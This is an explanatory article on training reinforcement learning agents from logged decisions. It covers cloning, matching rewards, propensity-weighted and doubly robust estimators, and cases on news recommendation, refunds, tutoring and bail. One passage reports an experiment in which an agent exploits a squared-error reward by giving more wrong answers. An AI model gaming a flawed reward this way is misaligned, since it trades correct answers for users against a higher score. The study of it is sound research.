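# Learning from logged decisions as a training signal for reinforcement learning agents

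## What a record of decisions contains and how it can train an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions that maximise a numerical reward. The agent faces a situation, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. A policy can be fixed (approve every loan applicant above some income) or partly random (approve each such applicant with 90% probability). Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a run of decisions. When a decision has no effect on the next situation, it can be judged by its own reward. Murphy's examples are a system that picks an advertisement for a web page and a doctor who picks a treatment for a patient in a clinical trial.

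The people who train the agent choose a reward, a number that they hope will track their actual objective, such as patients recovering or customers getting the refunds they are due.

Agents often generate their own experience, for instance by playing a game millions of times. A hospital can't let a half-trained agent try out treatments on patients, but it has years of treatment histories. Courts, shops, insurers and software companies have similar records. Such a record, or log, contains past decisions, each with the information available, the action taken and, in most cases, what followed. Learning from a fixed log with no new interaction is called offline learning. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe its appeal, which is that anyone with a large enough dataset could turn it into a policy. But an agent trained on a log may learn to repeat what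 people did, whether or not it served the objective.

### The log entry

A complete entry has four parts: the situation x, the action a, the outcome r, and the propensity p, which is the probability that the decision-maker would choose that action in that situation. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) uses this format for systems such as search engines and news sites, where x describes the visitor, a is the list of articles shown, and r is how many the visitor read. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) applies the same format to a patient and the available medications.

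The logging policy is the person or system that made the recorded decisions. Software that chooses partly at random can store the probability p when it makes each choice. People rarely put a number on this probability, so most logs of human decisions lack it. If the logging policy was a strict rule, p is 1 for the recorded action and 0 for every other action. The recorded situation x may also leave out things the decision-maker knew.

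A log entry records the outcome r only for the action taken. This is the main difference from ordinary supervised learning, where the label "cat" on a photograph also implies that "dog" and "horse" are wrong. If a visitor ignored an article about football, the entry does not show whether the same visitor would have read one about the election. That missing result is called a counterfactual outcome. Swaminathan and Joachims call logs biased because they over-represent the actions that the logging policy favoured, and incomplete because they lack feedback on the alternatives. Levine and colleagues describe the same problem as one of answering "what if" questions. A policy that improves on the log must at some point act differently from it, and the log contains no direct evidence of what would happen then.

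### Four ways to train on a log

The simplest way to train an agent on recorded decisions is behaviour cloning, which predicts the recorded action a from the recorded situation x. Murphy describes it as treating the policy as a classifier, with situations as inputs and actions as labels. Behaviour cloning does not use outcomes, so it assumes that the decisions were good.

Another way is to let the agent choose an action and reward it for matching the record, say with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is a decision-matching reward. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, used these two values to train agents on video games and simulated robots. The training procedure is reinforcement learning, since the agent acts, collects rewards and shifts towards actions that earned more. But the agent learns only to imitate the record, because the reward depends only on x and a. Reversing every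 outcome in the log, so that each success became a failure, would produce the same trained agent. Reddy and colleagues present their method as imitation learning and show that it is mathematically equivalent to a version of behaviour cloning with an added penalty term.

Rewarding agreement can teach an agent more than plain cloning does. In SQIL, the agent also learns to steer back towards situations that the demonstrations contain. *ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models to operate software tools by rewarding agreement with a larger model instead of a log. A small model earns reward when its action has the same meaning as one of the larger model's actions, whatever the wording or reasoning behind it. Average scores on four benchmarks outside the training data rose by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points. Imitating a capable teacher is often worthwhile, but Yuan and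 colleagues note that agreement does not guarantee correctness and that the teacher's errors become targets too.

A third option is an outcome reward, computed from what happened after each decision. This uses r in training, so the agent can learn that some recorded actions went badly and avoid them. In principle, it can make better decisions than the people in the log, but it has to estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently. Offline reinforcement learning algorithms differ mainly in how they guard against errors in those estimates.

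Finally, the log can supply material for a test or simulator that scores any action the agent proposes, including actions that nobody took. Because the score comes from running the test, it matters less that the log records outcomes only for the actions taken. But the test has to be right, and a log seldom contains everything needed to build a good one.

An agent trained to imitate logged decisions can perform worse than the system that made them, and training on corrected mistakes can improve it. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to replace the commercial language model that answered customers of the food-delivery service Keeta and could grant refunds, among other things. The team first trained a smaller model on records of the existing system's conversations. Inspectors (mostly another AI model, whose judgments were reviewed) then confirmed failures in 6.42% of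 the new model's conversations, compared with 4.60% for the existing system. The new model also did worse on this measure than it had before training. In five further rounds, the team found the first wrong decision in each failed conversation, constructed a corrected version and trained the model on that. The failure rate fell to 1.97%. User satisfaction, which did not depend on the inspectors, rose from 4.6 points below the old system to 1.7 points above it.

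Each new version also had to pass a test in a simulation that the team built from the company's written procedures. Software checked whether a refund had gone through in the simulated accounts, regardless of what the model told the customer. Both the corrections and the test therefore added knowledge that the original conversations did not contain.

### What a reward for agreement teaches

Cloning and decision-matching rewards both imitate the decision-maker, but they produce different policies when the record is inconsistent. Suppose a situation occurs 100 times in a log, and the decision-maker chose action A 70 times and B 30 times, with nothing in x to distinguish the cases. The agent chooses A with probability q.

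With a reward of 1 for matching a randomly drawn entry, the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

The expected reward rises with q, so the best policy sets q = 1, which means it always chooses A and earns 0.7. A policy that copied the recorded frequencies would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With any number of actions, always choosing the most frequently recorded one is best, because the expected reward is a weighted average of the recorded frequencies, and an average can't exceed its largest term.

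Behaviour cloning maximises the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action:

0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q = 0.7, and the policy reproduces the frequencies. The logarithm of B's probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, which keeps a cloned policy from ruling out an action that occurs in 30% of entries. Under the matching reward, ruling out B lowers the expected reward by at most 0.3. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the contrast through gradients, which determine the direction and size of each training update. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind cloning, divides each gradient by the current probability of success. If the policy gives a recorded action a probability of 0.01, the gradient for that action is therefore a hundred times larger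 than it would be under a 0/1 reward.

Yuan and colleagues work through the same 70/30 split and reach the same conclusion. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, explains that every problem with a fixed reward of this kind has a deterministic optimal policy, so solving one may not reproduce a decision-maker who makes different choices in the same situation. For a decision-maker who always makes the same choice in the same situation, Ciosek proves that, given enough data, the agent scores almost as well as the decision-maker on any bounded reward, including one that nobody wrote down. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better than the decision-maker.

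In practice the collapse onto A is often incomplete, because many algorithms, including the one SQIL is built on, add a bonus for randomness. If that bonus is the entropy of the policy (a measure of how spread out its choices are) with weight 0.1, the best q in this example is about 0.98. Only a weight near 0.47 would bring q back to 0.7, and the method provides no way to identify that value.

Whether any of this does harm depends on why the record is split. If the 30 B decisions were mistakes, always choosing A removes them and the agent improves on its source. If A and B were equally good, always choosing A loses nothing; *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) stresses that an agent can match a demonstrator's reward without matching how often the demonstrator took each action. The harm comes if B was right those 30 times for a reason the log omits, such as a photograph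 that the clerk looked at but nobody filed. Always choosing A gets all 30 wrong. Cloning does not fix this, because it keeps B in use but chooses it at random, and so is right in only 58 cases out of 100 on average.

One real log of this lopsided kind comes from a large delivery carrier. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system to audit liability for damaged shipments, and they treat the human reviewers' decisions as the correct answers. They refined a set of written rules rather than training an agent by reinforcement, but the scoring is the same. On the 993 cases used to develop the rules, approving every claim agrees with the reviewers 74.6% of the time, and the finished rules agree 79.6% of the time. On a further 1,462 cases the gap almost closes, with 76.6% for approving every claim and 77.3% for the rules.

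The finished system approves any case that its rules leave undecided. When Zha and colleagues sent those cases to a language model instead, agreement with the reviewers fell by 1.0 to 4.3 points on all three test sets, because the model rejected more claims than the reviewers had. On the 1,462 cases, the number of "false" rejections, meaning rejections of claims that a reviewer had approved, rose from 59 to 140. Some of these rejections may have been correct, but an agreement score counts them all as errors. Zha and colleagues also report a separate score for rejections, on which a system that approves every claim gets zero.

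The same doubt applies when the existing decision-maker is a machine. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model for routing court documents agrees with the language model already in use on 91% of them. This figure does not show which model was right about the other 9%, and the paper leaves the evaluation on real data to a later one.

### A refund log with a hidden error

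A perfectly consistent log can be worse than the 70/30 log, where the disagreement between entries is at least visible. Suppose a shop paid all 600 of its past refund claims under $100 and refused all 400 above that. Its auditors check whether a claim was valid only after the shop has paid it, so nobody at the shop knows that 300 of the 400 refused claims were valid.

An agent trained to match the record learns the recorded rule, "pay below $100, refuse above", and scores 1,000 out of 1,000, but it refuses all 300 valid claims. Cloning gives the same policy because the recorded decisions never depart from the rule. Holding back 200 claims for a test doesn't reveal the error, because the agent matches the record on all 200. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make the recorded decisions optimal, then trains the agent on it. This doesn't help either, because a reward for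 refusing large claims fits this log perfectly.

An outcome reward looks more promising. The agent would earn 1 for paying a valid claim, lose 1 for paying an invalid one and get 0 for refusing a claim. Every audited claim is under $100, so any estimate of the reward for paying a $150 claim has to be extrapolated from smaller ones. That estimate might be correct, but the log has no entry that could confirm or refute it.

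A better training method can't get around this with the same data. A second shop could have identical records even if all 400 of its large claims were fraudulent. Any method that uses only the log must treat the two shops alike, yet refusing every large claim would be right in all 400 cases at the second shop and in 100 of 400 at the first.

The shop needs information from outside the log. It could write a test from its refund terms, if the files still hold the delivery scans and photographs that the terms require. Or it could pay 20 randomly chosen large claims and have the auditors check them. On average, 15 would be valid, which would reveal the error. Those entries would also have known propensities, so the shop could use a class of estimators to evaluate policies that nobody has tried.

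### Coverage, confounders and credit

The refund log lacks coverage, which is the extent to which a log contains the actions that a new policy would take in the same situations. Coverage therefore depends on the policy. The refund log covers "refuse above $100" completely and "pay above $100" not at all, so an agent that copies the record never encounters a gap. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that if the logging policy followed a strict rule, or never tried some actions, it is easy to construct cases where learning stays suboptimal even with unlimited data. Levine and colleagues say that high-reward actions missing from a log may be impossible to discover, and that they knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

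A log that contains the right actions can still mislead if it omits a confounder, a factor that influenced both the recorded decision and its outcome. This omission can bias estimates. In a variant of the refund example, clerks paid 50 of the 400 large claims, choosing customers they knew to be honest, and the auditors found 48 of the 50 valid. An agent that sees only amounts and outcomes would estimate that 96% of large claims are valid, but the rate among the other 350 is 72% (252 claims). The customers' honesty, which the clerks knew about but the log does not record, influenced both the payment and the result. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) traces the difficulty of learning from recorded behaviour to such unobserved confounders. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same problem for imitation, where the learner copies an expert without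 seeing what the expert saw.

A refund claim involves one decision and one result, but many logs hold long sequences of decisions with a single result at the end. These logs add the problem of credit assignment, which means working out how much each decision contributed to the result. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates this with chess, where the agent receives +1, 0 or −1 after the last move although the whole sequence of moves produced the result. Besides the delay, it can be hard to tell a lucky outcome from one that an informed decision caused, as Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023) stress in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A player can blunder on move 20 and win because the opponent blundered on move 21. Working out move 20's effect on the result would require knowing how the game would have gone after a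 different move 20, and the log contains only the game that the players played.

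## News recommendation: learning from choices made partly at random

A logging policy that chooses at random avoids two of the problems in the refund log. Every action has a known chance of appearing in the record, which ensures coverage, and information missing from the log can't have influenced the choice, which rules out confounders. Yahoo collected such a log from its front page in 2009. Each visitor either clicked or didn't as soon as an article appeared, so there was also no need to divide credit between earlier and later decisions.

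### Random articles on Yahoo's front page

The main panel of Yahoo's front page highlighted one news article with a large picture and a summary. Editors refreshed the pool of candidate articles hourly, and Yahoo wanted to highlight the one each visitor was most likely to click. For a random share of page views, its software chose the article uniformly at random from the pool. The log of these views records the article shown, some features of the visitor and the article, and whether the visitor clicked. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used about 4.7 million of these events from 1 May 2009 to tune several algorithms, and about 36 million from 3 to 9 May to compare them.

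Their baseline algorithm ignores who the visitor is. It usually shows the article with the highest click rate so far, and sometimes a random one in case a better article has had too few views. The new algorithm, LinUCB, gives each article a a score for a visitor with features x:

θ_a·x + α√(xᵀA_a⁻¹x)

It then shows the article with the highest score. The first term is the predicted click rate, with a separate set of weights θ_a for each article. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by α. The matrix A_a accumulates the features of visitors who have seen the article, so the bonus shrinks as more visitors with similar features see it. The features are only six numbers. Five describe how closely the visitor matches each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth is a constant.

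To keep Yahoo's click rates confidential, Li and colleagues report them as multiples of the rate for articles chosen at random. The baseline reached 1.596 and LinUCB 1.795, a gain of 12.5%. A policy that showed everyone the article that turned out to be most popular reached only 1.615, so nearly all of the gain came from matching articles to visitors. When the algorithms learned from only 1% of the events, a version of LinUCB that applies what it learns about one article to others beat the baseline by 20.1%.

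### Scoring a new policy by replay

The team computed these figures by running each algorithm through the log, one event at a time, rather than testing it on live visitors. If the algorithm picked the article that the visitor had seen, they counted the result and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, they discarded the event.

With K articles in the pool, a randomly chosen article matches the algorithm's pick with probability 1/K, regardless of who the visitor is or what the algorithm has learned so far. The retained events therefore come from a random sample of visitors. Li and colleagues prove that if visitors behave independently and their tastes are stable, any given history of choices and clicks is exactly as likely in replay as it would be live.

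Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) checked this against real traffic in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, using about 40 million random events from ten days in November 2009. The pool held about 20 articles at a time, so replay kept only around 2 million events. Over the same ten days, Yahoo served another group of visitors the article with the highest estimated click rate, updating its choice every five minutes. Replaying that policy on the random log gave click rates very close to the live ones, both per article and per day. Visitors in the live group kept seeing the same article, which may have made them less likely to click, so the team counted repeated views of an article as one.

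The test was harder for algorithms that keep learning. Yahoo's business rules sometimed forced an article onto the page without this being logged, so replayed and live click rates could differ for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the ratio between the two rates was the same for different algorithms. It was nearly the same for two simple algorithms, where plotting one ratio against the other over 16 days gave a line with a slope of 1.019. For a simple and a more personalised algorithm, the slope was 1.113 over 18 days. If that line passes near the origin, the two algorithms' ratios differed by about 11%, which is almost as large as LinUCB's 12.5% gain. Li and colleagues conclude that replay gives a reliable comparison between algorithms. That seems right for large differences, but a gain the size of LinUCB's on a log would still need a live test.

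### Three estimators

Choosing uniformly at random is impractical for most organisations, and replay discards most of the log. More general estimators work with any logging policy that gives each relevant action some chance of being chosen. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares three of them. Each estimates the average reward of a new policy π, which takes action π(x) in situation x.

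The direct method fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward of any action a in any situation x. To evaluate a new policy π, it averages r̂(x, π(x)) over the logged situations. The estimate is only as accurate as the model. The model is fitted mostly to actions the logging policy favoured, which may not be the ones the new policy would take.

Inverse propensity weighting does without a reward model. It keeps the entries in which the new policy agrees with the recorded action, and divides each reward by the propensity p. With m equal to 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average of

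m·r / p.

So an action that the logging policy took one time in ten counts ten times. In the Yahoo log, every propensity is 1/K, and for a fixed policy the method gives nearly the same estimate as replay.

The refund example shows why the division works. If the shop had paid each of its 400 large claims, 300 of them valid, at random with a probability of 10%, it would have paid about 40, and its auditors would have found about 30 of those valid. With a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, those 30 count as 300, the correct total. With the earlier reward of 1 for a valid payment and −1 for an invalid one, the policy "pay every large claim" scores 10 × (30 − 10) = 200, against 0 for refusing them all.

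The doubly robust estimator starts from the reward model's prediction and uses weighting only to correct it. It averages

r̂(x, π(x)) + m·(r − r̂(x, a)) / p.

Suppose the shop's model, extrapolating from small claims, predicts that 90% of large claims are valid. The direct method would give an estimate of 360 valid claims. But among the 40 large claims that the shop paid, the model predicts 36 valid ones and the auditors find 30. Multiplying the shortfall of 6 by 10 gives a correction of 60, which lowers the estimate to 300. This estimate is right even though the model is wrong. It would also be right if the model were correct and the propensities wrong, because the corrections would then average zero. Dudík and colleagues show that if both are wrong, the bias is the average product of the two errors, so two small errors leave a very small bias.

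"Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning" tested the estimators on nine classification datasets. The task was to estimate a classifier's error rate, knowing only whether one random guess per example was correct. On a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, the typical error of the estimate was 0.213 for the direct method, 0.049 for weighting and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator. On the two smallest datasets, with 336 and 214 examples, the weighting estimates varied so much that the direct method was more accurate despite its bias. The doubly robust estimator beat both there too.

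The differences grew when the team trained new classifiers on the estimated rewards. On one set of handwritten digits, a classifier trained with weighting got 64% of cases wrong, compared with 9% for the same algorithm trained with doubly robust estimates. A longer paper, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), combines the estimator with a form of replay, for policies that learn as they go. The combination uses more of the log but introduces a small bias that the user can control.

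### When propensities are small

Weighted estimates are correct on average, but a single one can be far from the true value. In the refund example with a 10% chance of payment, the estimate of 300 valid claims has a standard deviation of about 52. With a 1% chance, the shop would pay about four large claims and count each valid one as 100. The standard deviation would rise to about 172, and about one time in 20, none of the paid claims would be valid and the estimate would be zero.

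The variance grows with (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at a propensity of 10% and 99 at 1%. Weighting multiplies this factor by the square of the reward, while the doubly robust estimator multiplies it by the square of the reward model's error. In the 10% case, even the model that wrongly predicts 90% valid claims cuts the standard deviation from 52 to about 27. (Over a long sequence of decisions the weights multiply, which is a serious problem in the sepsis case.)

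Noisy estimates do more damage in training than in evaluation. Training searches through many policies for the one with the highest estimated reward, and so tends to find policies whose estimates are too high by luck. Swaminathan and Joachims respond in two ways. They cap each weight at a maximum, which adds some bias but stops a few rare entries from dominating. They also subtract a penalty for uncertainty. In terms of rewards, training then maximises

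estimated reward − λ√(Var/n),

where Var is the variance of the weighted rewards over the n log entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy that resembles the logging policy pays a small penalty. One that relies on rarely tried actions pays a large one, and wins only if its estimated reward is high enough to make up for it. Swaminathan and Joachims call this principle counterfactual risk minimisation.

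The same objective has a less obvious flaw. If a log records only losses, a policy that takes none of the recorded actions has an estimated loss of zero with no variance, which is the best possible estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this by rescaling the outcomes so that the worst possible one counts as zero and every other one as a gain, which gives such a policy the worst possible estimate instead.

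They tried the method on four datasets in which each item can carry several labels, using a simulated log of guesses and the number of errors in each. On the dataset with the most labels, the logging policy got 3.4 labels wrong per item. Weighting with a cap reduced this to 2.8, and adding the penalty reduced it to 2.2. On another dataset the penalty made almost no difference (0.918 errors against 0.921). The improvement shrank when they made the logging policy less random. With almost no randomness left, the penalty kept the new policy from doing worse than the logging policy's most likely choices, but the new policy had only learned to reproduce them.

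The overlap between policies also matters in live experiments. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns visitors to one of two versions of a system and compares average outcomes. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, notes that when both versions would take the same action, the outcome adds noise to the comparison but no information about the difference. Jeunen treats the random assignment as part of the logging policy and weights each outcome by the difference between the two versions' probabilities for the action, divided by the action's overall probability, so cases where the versions agree get a weight of zero. Jeunen proves that, with a suitable baseline subtracted from the outcomes, the variance is never higher than in the standard comparison, and supports this with simulations.

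### Right-or-wrong feedback for a language model

A language model that routes customers' messages produces a log much like Yahoo's. The company sees whether someone had to correct the model's choice, but when the choice was wrong, the log may not show the right one. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) describes a common practice of fine-tuning only on the decisions that turned out right, and tests how useful the discarded failures are for training.

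The experiments use a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, which reads a message and a list of options and gives each option a probability. One dataset, Banking77, contains messages from bank customers, and Yuan offered the model ten possible meanings for each. The untrained starting model (untrained on this dataset, that is) created the log by choosing partly at random. For each entry, the training loss is

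(r − p_a)²,

where r is 1 if the chosen option was right and 0 if it was wrong, and p_a is the probability that the model now gives that option. Training therefore raises the probability of options that proved right and lowers that of options that proved wrong. This is the direct method again, with the model's own probability serving as the predicted reward.

After 5,000 logged decisions, the model trained this way was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a model trained only on confirmed answers and 85.1% for the starting model. The 93.1% figure is an average of three training runs, while the 90.5% figure comes from a single run. With only 500 decisions, the two methods tied.

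The difference was larger among confident answers, which matter if a company lets the model act alone above some confidence threshold and sends the other cases to a person. At a 95% threshold, the model trained only on successes kept 91.6% of its answers and got 94.2% of those right, while the model trained on all feedback kept 74.3% and got 98.6% of those right. Per 1,000 messages, the model trained on all feedback would make about 10 confident mistakes instead of 53, but a person would handle 257 messages instead of 84. Greater caution doesn't explain all of this difference, because when Yuan allowed each model a 5% error rate and let the threshold vary, the model trained on all feedback kept more answers, 95.7% against 88.8%.

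Discarding failures loses useful information because the successes are mostly cases that the starting model already handled well. The failures show where it goes wrong, and each one rules out an option. Banking77 may exaggerate the benefit of keeping failures a little, since Yuan's option list always included "other", which was never correct, and the model learns from failures to avoid it. But the gain was much larger on a second dataset, of messages labelled with one of six emotions, which had no such option. Only 47% of the logged choices in that dataset were right, so keeping only successes discarded more than half of the log. In a single run, the model trained on all feedback was 21.7 points more accurate than the one trained only on successes.

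Yuan also tried propensity weights, but they didn't improve the results. The loss trains the model to estimate how likely option a is to be right for message x, and that probability doesn't depend on how often the logging policy chose a. Weights only change which errors training prioritises when the model is too limited to fit all the answers. Here the logging policy gave every option some chance and the model was flexible enough to fit the answers, so the weights had little to correct. The experiment did not include counterfactual risk minimisation or the doubly robust estimator.

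All this feedback was simulated from the datasets' correct labels, so it arrived immediately and, in the main experiments, matched those labels exactly. Real feedback is slower and less reliable; for example, a customer may give up after a wrong answer. When Yuan reversed 30% of the outcomes at random and trained to the end, accuracy fell to 73.4%, below the starting model's. Yuan limited the loss to 4.1 points by stopping earlier, when the model best predicted outcomes held back from training.

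### When reinforcement learning is unnecessary

The squared error works as a loss, but Yuan found that it fails as a reinforcement learning reward. If the reward for a sampled answer is 1 − (r − p_a)², a right answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.6 earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.1 earns more, 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, because a low probability was a good forecast for a wrong answer. The agent then learns to give more wrong answers. In one run, accuracy on questions about a sentiment scale fell from 63.6% to 11.1%. A plain reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong avoided this drop.

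Yuan ran a further experiment in which the correct label was available for every example. It compared ordinary supervised training with four methods that learn from right-or-wrong feedback on sampled answers, two of them reinforcement learning. The experiment measured calibration, or how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, on four sets of labels that were new to the model. None of the four methods beat supervised training followed by a single adjustment to the overall confidence level. Supervised training on full labels also did better on Banking77, where it reached 94.6%, 1.5 points above the best use of logged feedback. The gap was wider in Swaminathan and Joachims's experiment, with 1.2 errors per item for full labels and 2.2 for logged feedback.

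When the correct labels are known, there are no missing counterfactual outcomes for a reinforcement learning method to estimate. If the refund shop could find out later which of its old claims were valid, it should train an ordinary classifier on those labels. Logged feedback is worth using when finding the right answer would cost too much or when nobody ever learns it.

### Tutoring records without propensities

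Many logs record outcomes but not propensities, so researchers have to estimate the propensities. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, using records from tutoring systems in everyday use. The largest dataset came from Pix, a system that teaches digital skills, and covered 100,000 students and almost 3 million answers. The team placed students and exercises on a common scale, on which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the exercise's difficulty. The action is the difficulty of the next exercise. The reward for a correct answer is the exercise's difficulty minus that of the easiest exercise available, and a wrong answer gets no reward. For propensities, they estimated how likely a student of a given ability was to receive each level of difficulty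 at each point in the session.

For Pix, the best new policy scored 38.9% above the existing one on students whose records were not used in training. For one dataset from another platform, ASSISTments, the gain was 23.8%. These are estimates from logs, and no student has yet worked through exercises the new policies chose.

An older set of ASSISTments records gave a much smaller gain of about 7%, because the system had assigned similar difficulties to everyone, which left little evidence about alternatives. The estimators also disagreed on these records about a policy of assigning harder exercises. The direct method rated it at 0.787 because its model predicted successes that the log did not support, while weighting rated it at 0.537, below the existing policy's 0.641.

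The Pix result is less well supported than Yahoo's in two ways. Students on such systems may pick some exercises themselves, and a student who picks a hard one may know that they can solve it. That knowledge is a confounder that estimated propensities do not remove. The reward also differs from the objective, as Girard and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures success on hard exercises rather than how much students learned. Under their model, an average Pix student earns the highest expected reward on exercises that they would solve about 73% of the time. Adding some very easy exercises would raise that figure without changing how students learn, because the reward measures difficulty from the easiest exercise.

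### Choices that use up a supply

All the estimators in this section treat each decision as separate, which can reduce the total reward even if every reward prediction is correct. Tanaka, Narita and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning with Limited Supply*, imagine a shop with three customers and three coupons, for 30%, 50% and 70% off. The 50% coupon has the highest expected reward for every customer, followed by the 70% one. If each customer gets the best remaining coupon on arrival, the shop earns 420 on average across every possible order of arrival. The best allocation earns 540 by giving the 50% coupon to the customer who would spend the most with it, and the 70% coupon to the one customer for whom it is nearly as good as the 50% one. Tanaka and colleagues get the same result by subtracting each coupon's average reward across customers from its predicted reward for the current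 customer, so that a coupon goes to someone for whom it is unusually valuable.

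## Bail decisions: outcomes known only for people released

Yahoo's log recorded whether a visitor clicked, no matter which article they saw, but a log of bail decisions records the outcome for only one of the two possible actions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. If the judge releases the defendant, the court later finds out whether they came back for their hearings. A defendant in jail can't miss a hearing, so the log doesn't show what they would have done if released.

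*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) is named for this difficulty. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and here the judges' choices determine which labels exist. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge jails 30 who seemed evasive and releases the other 70, of whom 7 miss a hearing. A model trained on the released defendants estimates the risk at 10%. If half of the 30 in jail would also have missed a hearing, the true rate for all 100 is 22%. The evasive manner is a confounder that nobody recorded, and the judge did not record a propensity either.

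### The New York City records

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Their main dataset has 554,689 cases in which a judge made a pretrial decision. The judges released 73.6% of these defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. State law at the time told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't return, so failure to appear was the natural outcome to predict. (The paper often calls this outcome "crime" for short.)

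The team trained a model on released defendants, using their current charges, criminal record and age, but not their race or sex. They treated the judge's decision as a choice between release and jail. This is a simplification, because a judge can also set money bail, and release then depends on whether the defendant can pay it.

Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Information that judges had but the file lacked can't easily explain these releases, because if judges had used it to pick out the safer people in this group, most of those they released should have appeared in court. Judges may still have had reasons for release unrelated to the risk of a missed hearing.

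### Comparing strict and lenient judges

The team needed a way to test whether a model would make better decisions overall without guessing what jailed people would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by the same five researchers, provides one, called contraction. It relies on two facts about many courts: cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others.

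Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 120 miss a hearing. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 96 miss one. Contraction ranks the lenient judge's 900 releases by the model's predicted risk and treats the riskiest 100 as detained. That leaves 800 releases, the same number as the strict judge released, and the log has an outcome for each because the lenient judge released them all. If 40 of the 100 treated as detained missed a hearing, 80 missed hearings remain, compared with the strict judge's 96.

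The random assignment of cases matters because it makes the two groups of 1,000 comparable, including in ways the file doesn't capture. Strictly, the method evaluates a lenient judge followed by a model that detains some more people. The result applies to the model alone only if the model would also have jailed the 100 people the lenient judge jailed. The method can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

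Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing cases from the same borough, year, month and day of the week. The strictest fifth detained 22.3 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 30.7% fewer failures to appear. Starting from the lenient judges' releases, the model could achieve the same reduction by detaining only 11.2 percentage points more defendants. If it detained as many people as the strictest judges did, failures to appear would fall by 49.8%.

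The strictest judges did so much worse than the model because they detained additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of working down from the riskiest defendants.

### Simulating a full replacement

The paper's best-known figures come from a different exercise, in which the model decides every case. If the number of people in jail stays the same, failures to appear fall by 24.7%, from 11.3 to 8.5 per 100 defendants. If failures to appear don't increase, the number of people in jail can fall by 41.9%.

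This simulation releases some people whom the judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in outcomes that nobody observed. They assumed that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with a similar file. In the example of the evasive defendants, that assumption would put the risk for the 30 people in jail at 10%, when their actual risk is 50%. They also assumed that courts would follow the model's ranking in every case. The contraction results are better evidence that the model ranks defendants well, while the 24.7% and 41.9% figures are estimates of what full replacement could achieve if the missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones.

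*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) reports that the method used to fill in missing outcomes affects a bail model's predictions more than the choice of model does, and that every such method depends on assumptions nobody can verify. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports that when judges see more than the algorithm does, a log can narrow the estimate to a range for certain measures of loss. A single number requires assuming that the recorded information explains which outcomes are missing and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

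### Training on the differences between judges

Contraction tests a finished model. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the differences between judges to train one. They treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects who gets released but has no other connection with how defendants behave. For defendants with features X, they estimate the probability of an outcome as

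Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X),

where Z is the judge, D is 1 for release and 0 for detention, and Y is 1 if the outcome occurred.

Suppose all the defendants in the contraction example had the same file. The lenient judge released 100 more people than the strict one and saw 24 more missed hearings, so the formula gives a risk of 24%.

That answer is impossible. Of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants, 120 missed a hearing and 100 stayed in jail. If everyone had been released, the rate would be between 12%, if none of those 100 missed a hearing, and 22%, if all of them did. The formula fails because it assumes that the defendants on whom the judges differ are of average risk. Here they are riskier than average, as one would expect if both judges readily release the safest people. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for most uses.

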